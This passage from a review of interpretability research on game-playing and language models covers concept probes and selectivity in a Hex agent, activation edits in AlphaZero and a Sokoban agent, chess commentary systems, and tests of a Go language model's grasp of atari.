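Hex players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two edges with a chain wins. The researchers studied a publicly available AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board. Playing Black, the side that wins with perfect play, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of that size.

They chose nine concepts from guides for Hex players. Seven describe patterns that help a player connect pieces. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of friendly pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. The other two concepts, dead cells and captured cells, describe cells where a move is useless to either player.

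For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the concept's pattern along with random enemy pieces. The rest had matching pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered across the board. Counting pieces therefore could not help a probe tell the two kinds of board apart, though it may have raised the Go scores for words like "pincer" and "fuseki".

The team also trained probes on the network's activations for shuffled boards, in which one fixed rearrangement moved every cell to a new place. A shuffled board carries the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex, so training on Hex should not have prepared the network to detect them. The team reported the difference between the two accuracies, known as selectivity:

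selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

A probe that was 95% accurate on real boards and 70% accurate on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 25 percentage points. Selectivity is a stricter measure than the Go study's ROC AUC scores, which include any performance a probe could have achieved from the board alone.

The researchers made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, chains of pieces already joined the pattern to the player's edges, so using it would win the game. In the long-term version, the pattern had no such links, so using it would help the player but not win the game. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the network's final layers and long-term concepts best in its middle layers.

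This lends some support to the idea that the Go keywords peaked in later layers because they were relevant to the next move rather than because they were abstract, since a bridge is equally abstract whether or not it decides the game. However, the Hex researchers conjectured that short-term concepts may sit in late layers either because they feed directly into the choice of move or because the network needs more layers to take in a chain that crosses the whole board.

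For the behavioural tests, the team built 100 positions for each concept. In the bridge tests, Black's bridge is the last link in a winning chain, and White is also one step from winning. White plays into one of the bridge's two cells, and Black passes only by playing in the other. The positions need this immediate threat from White because the agent's training rewarded winning but not winning quickly. Without the threat, the agent passed less often because it sometimes took a longer route to victory.

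By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful concepts to win. Its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The tree search seems to have found the right moves first, and the network, which learns to match the search's choices, then learned to represent the concepts. The Go probes examined networks without search, so a concept they missed completely could still have shaped the moves of the full ELF OpenGo program.

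The agent did less well with dead and captured cells. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead. A move in either wastes a turn. The researchers let the agent play on against itself from positions with such cells, and in 25% of the tests the fully trained agent filled one. Probes could detect both concepts in its activations, though less well than they detected the other seven.

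The agent may have represented these concepts too weakly to use them reliably. Its training may also not have discouraged wasted moves, because they don't change a result that is already certain. In one position that Black was sure to win, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. The researchers suggest that this also happened in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, when commentators called one of its late moves "slack". A failed behavioural test therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a concept, especially if its training didn't reward using that concept.

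Passing a test is limited evidence too. Every test of a helpful concept required the agent to stop an opponent who was about to win, so a general skill at this might explain some of the passes. The researchers also did not check whether the agent misplayed the boards on which its probes failed.

### New concepts and edited activations

The Go and Hex researchers, like McGrath and colleagues in chess, looked for concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. They searched for directions in the network's activations that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from inferior lines that its search had considered. They kept those that an earlier version of the network could learn from examples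 and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new puzzles. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The researchers call this a proof of concept, since the sample was small and the exercise may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. Unlike the Go keywords, these concepts have exact locations in the network but no names, and the researchers could describe them only loosely.

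Once researchers have a direction for a concept, they can change the activations along it and see whether the network's choices change. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, did this for known strategic themes in chess. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a theme helped its network solve more puzzles on that theme. The gains were larger for directions that had identified their theme more accurately.

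Bush and colleagues ran a more specific test on the Sokoban agent whose future moves they had decoded. For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and, if so, from which direction. To make the agent represent a particular answer for a square, the researchers added the probe's weights for that answer, w, to the agent's activations for that square, g:

g′ = g + w

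They designed levels with a short route and a long route to the boxes. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers then added the probe weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. With this change in its third and final layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when the weights were of similar size but came from untrained probes. The agent's choice of route therefore depends on the information the probes had found.

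A similar experiment in Go would be possible in principle, because each probe in the 2022 study also learned a list of weights, but the results would be harder to interpret. The Sokoban probes predict the agent's own path, so it is clear how the agent should behave if someone edits that prediction. In Go, there is no such obvious answer for which move a network should choose if someone adds "sente" to its activations. A keyword's weights might also encode something else, such as the stage of the game, and an edit would change that too.

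### Chess engines joined to language models

Tomlin and colleagues had proposed a different next step, which was to compare the Go networks' activations with representations of the comments richer than keyword labels, such as those inside a large language model. They also suggested that comments might help train better players.

Later chess research connected engines and language models for a different purpose, to produce better commentary. Jaechang Kim and colleagues introduced concept-guided chess commentary in 2024. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (2026), Harini, Singh and colleagues group it with systems that pass an engine's output to a language model as text.

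Harini and colleagues instead trained a small network to convert the activations of the chess engine Lc0 into 32 extra inputs for the language model Qwen3-14B. An automated judge gave the resulting game commentary an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.40 for a version that received the engine's output only as text. Lc0's activations evidently contain information that helps with commentary, but the experiment does not show which concepts are involved. The team also built a Go version and tested it on predicting human players' moves.

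### Commentary trained to match an engine

Two studies in 2026 again used reviews from the Go Teaching Ladder. In June, Ananthula and Kumarappan asked in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) whether a language model's explanations reflect the information inside it. Their Go experiment used 3,748 positions from 954 reviewed games. They do not cite the 2022 study, and nothing in their paper indicates that they used its dataset rather than the Ladder's own archive.

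Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a small language model from scratch on sequences of a position, a commentary and a claim about who was winning. The claim gave Black's chance of winning as one of ten bands, based on estimates from KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine. A linear classifier was trained to predict the band from the model's average activations over the commentary. It resembles the 2022 probes, except that its errors were added to the language model's training objective, so the model learned to make the band easy to predict from its activations.

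The classifier chose the correct band 81.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% in a version without this training. The gap shows that the training worked, but not that a language model represents an engine's judgement without it. The 25.1% is also a poor baseline, because the researchers didn't train the classifier in that version either. A probe fitted afterwards, as in the 2022 study, might have done much better. Always guessing the more common of the two extreme bands would be right at least 28% of the time, since together they make up about 56% of the positions.

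It is also unclear whether experts wrote the commentary. One part of the paper's appendix describes it as real expert analysis, but another states that, for this experiment, the researchers generated the text from templates using the balance of stones, control of the centre and KataGo's own estimate of the winning chances. If they did, the text already contained much of the answer, and we can learn little about human comments from the 81.1%.

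The researchers' broader conclusion comes mainly from an experiment with computer code. Facts about a program could be predicted from the model's activations with 98.6% accuracy using a similar classifier, yet the model wrote fluent explanations of unrelated programs, such as describing a sorting program as one that adds up a list. This happened partly because programs were deliberately paired with the wrong explanations in the training data. But giving the classifier's errors up to 10,000 times as much weight did not improve the explanations, because penalizing those errors changes the model's activations without directly rewarding it for writing the right words. Ananthula and Kumarappan edited activations to test for causal influence in simpler settings, but not in Go.

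### Testing a Go language model on atari

In October, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) used the 2022 dataset directly in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*. They started with LoGos, a seven-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained to recommend and explain Go moves. Its creators had reported that it could choose a suitable move but still misuse Go terms when explaining it.

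Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LoGos on 9,398 commented moves from the dataset. The model learned to write a Go term for a candidate move, an estimate of the player's chance of winning and a comment, given the board and the earlier moves. Human reviewers wrote the comments, KataGo supplied the winning chances, and hand-written rules assigned each move one of five terms, with atari taking priority when more than one applied. The rules avoid the main problem with keyword labels, which is that reviewers often don't mention an atari.

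The researchers then built 1,000 pairs of positions from professional games, where the two positions in each pair differ only in the location of one stone. In the first position, a certain move puts an enemy group in atari, and the opponent has to respond. In the second, the relocated stone gives the group an extra liberty, so the same move doesn't put it in atari and the opponent can ignore it. KataGo's average estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move is 48.0% in the first position and 4.6% in the second.

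LoGos judged the move correctly in both positions in 14.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each position. It called the move atari in both positions in 58.1% of pairs and in neither position in 25.8%. It therefore gave the same answer to both positions in about 84% of pairs, even though the correct answer always changed.

Testing the positions separately would have made LoGos look much better. It recognised the real atari in 72.7% of the first positions. It also didn't call every move atari, since it correctly answered "not atari" for an alternative move elsewhere on the board in both positions of 91.8% of pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that LoGos responds to features of groups that are short of liberties but does not reliably work out whether exactly one liberty is left. This explanation fits the results of a related test, in which its accuracy fell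 from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

LoGos receives the board as rows of numbers in text, without the liberty counts that the 2022 imitation agent was given, so it has to determine which stones are connected and how many liberties they have.

The researchers also tested whether LoGos could identify when an atari is worth playing. They added 500 positions in which a move puts a group in atari, but the opponent gains more by giving up the stones and playing elsewhere. In every position, LoGos estimated the winning chances after the atari move and after a good alternative. The researchers counted a preference only when one estimate was above 50% and the other was below.

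| Position | When LoGos called the move atari, it preferred the move | When it did not, it preferred the move | KataGo's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari that needs a response | 96.0% | 40.9% | About as good as the alternative |
| One stone relocated, no atari | 90.8% | 50.0% | Much worse |
| Atari that the opponent can ignore | 73.1% | 26.3% | Much worse |

In all three kinds of position, LoGos was more likely to prefer a move it had labeled atari. For the positions with a relocated stone, a single misreading of the board could explain this, because wrongly identifying an atari would give the model some reason to rate the move highly. That does not explain the last row, where the atari is real but the move is still bad. There, the model may be treating atari as a sign of a good move without checking what the opponent would lose by ignoring it.

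These percentages are based on few positions, about 65 for the 90.8% and about 19 for the 26.3%, as calculated from the published figures. LoGos showed a clear preference in only 8.7% of the positions with a relocated stone and 9.0% of those with an atari that the opponent can ignore. Most of the time, both of its estimates fell on the same side of 50%, often close to 0% or 100%. Its training data may have contributed to this, since 45.2% of the winning chances in it were below 1% or above 99%.

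Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label causes the preference. It could, because LoGos writes the term before the estimate and each word it writes can affect later ones. Researchers could test this by inserting "atari" or another term into the model's answer and checking whether its estimate changes. Chen and colleagues also tested only one model and did not compare different kinds of training, so their results can't show whether the reviewers' comments or the rule-based terms helped LoGos.

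Their tests also cover only what LoGos writes. The model might represent the number of liberties correctly in its activations and still write the wrong term. Linear probes on the same pairs of positions could check this. If a probe detected the relocated stone's effect, the error would lie somewhere between the model's encoding of the board and its output text.
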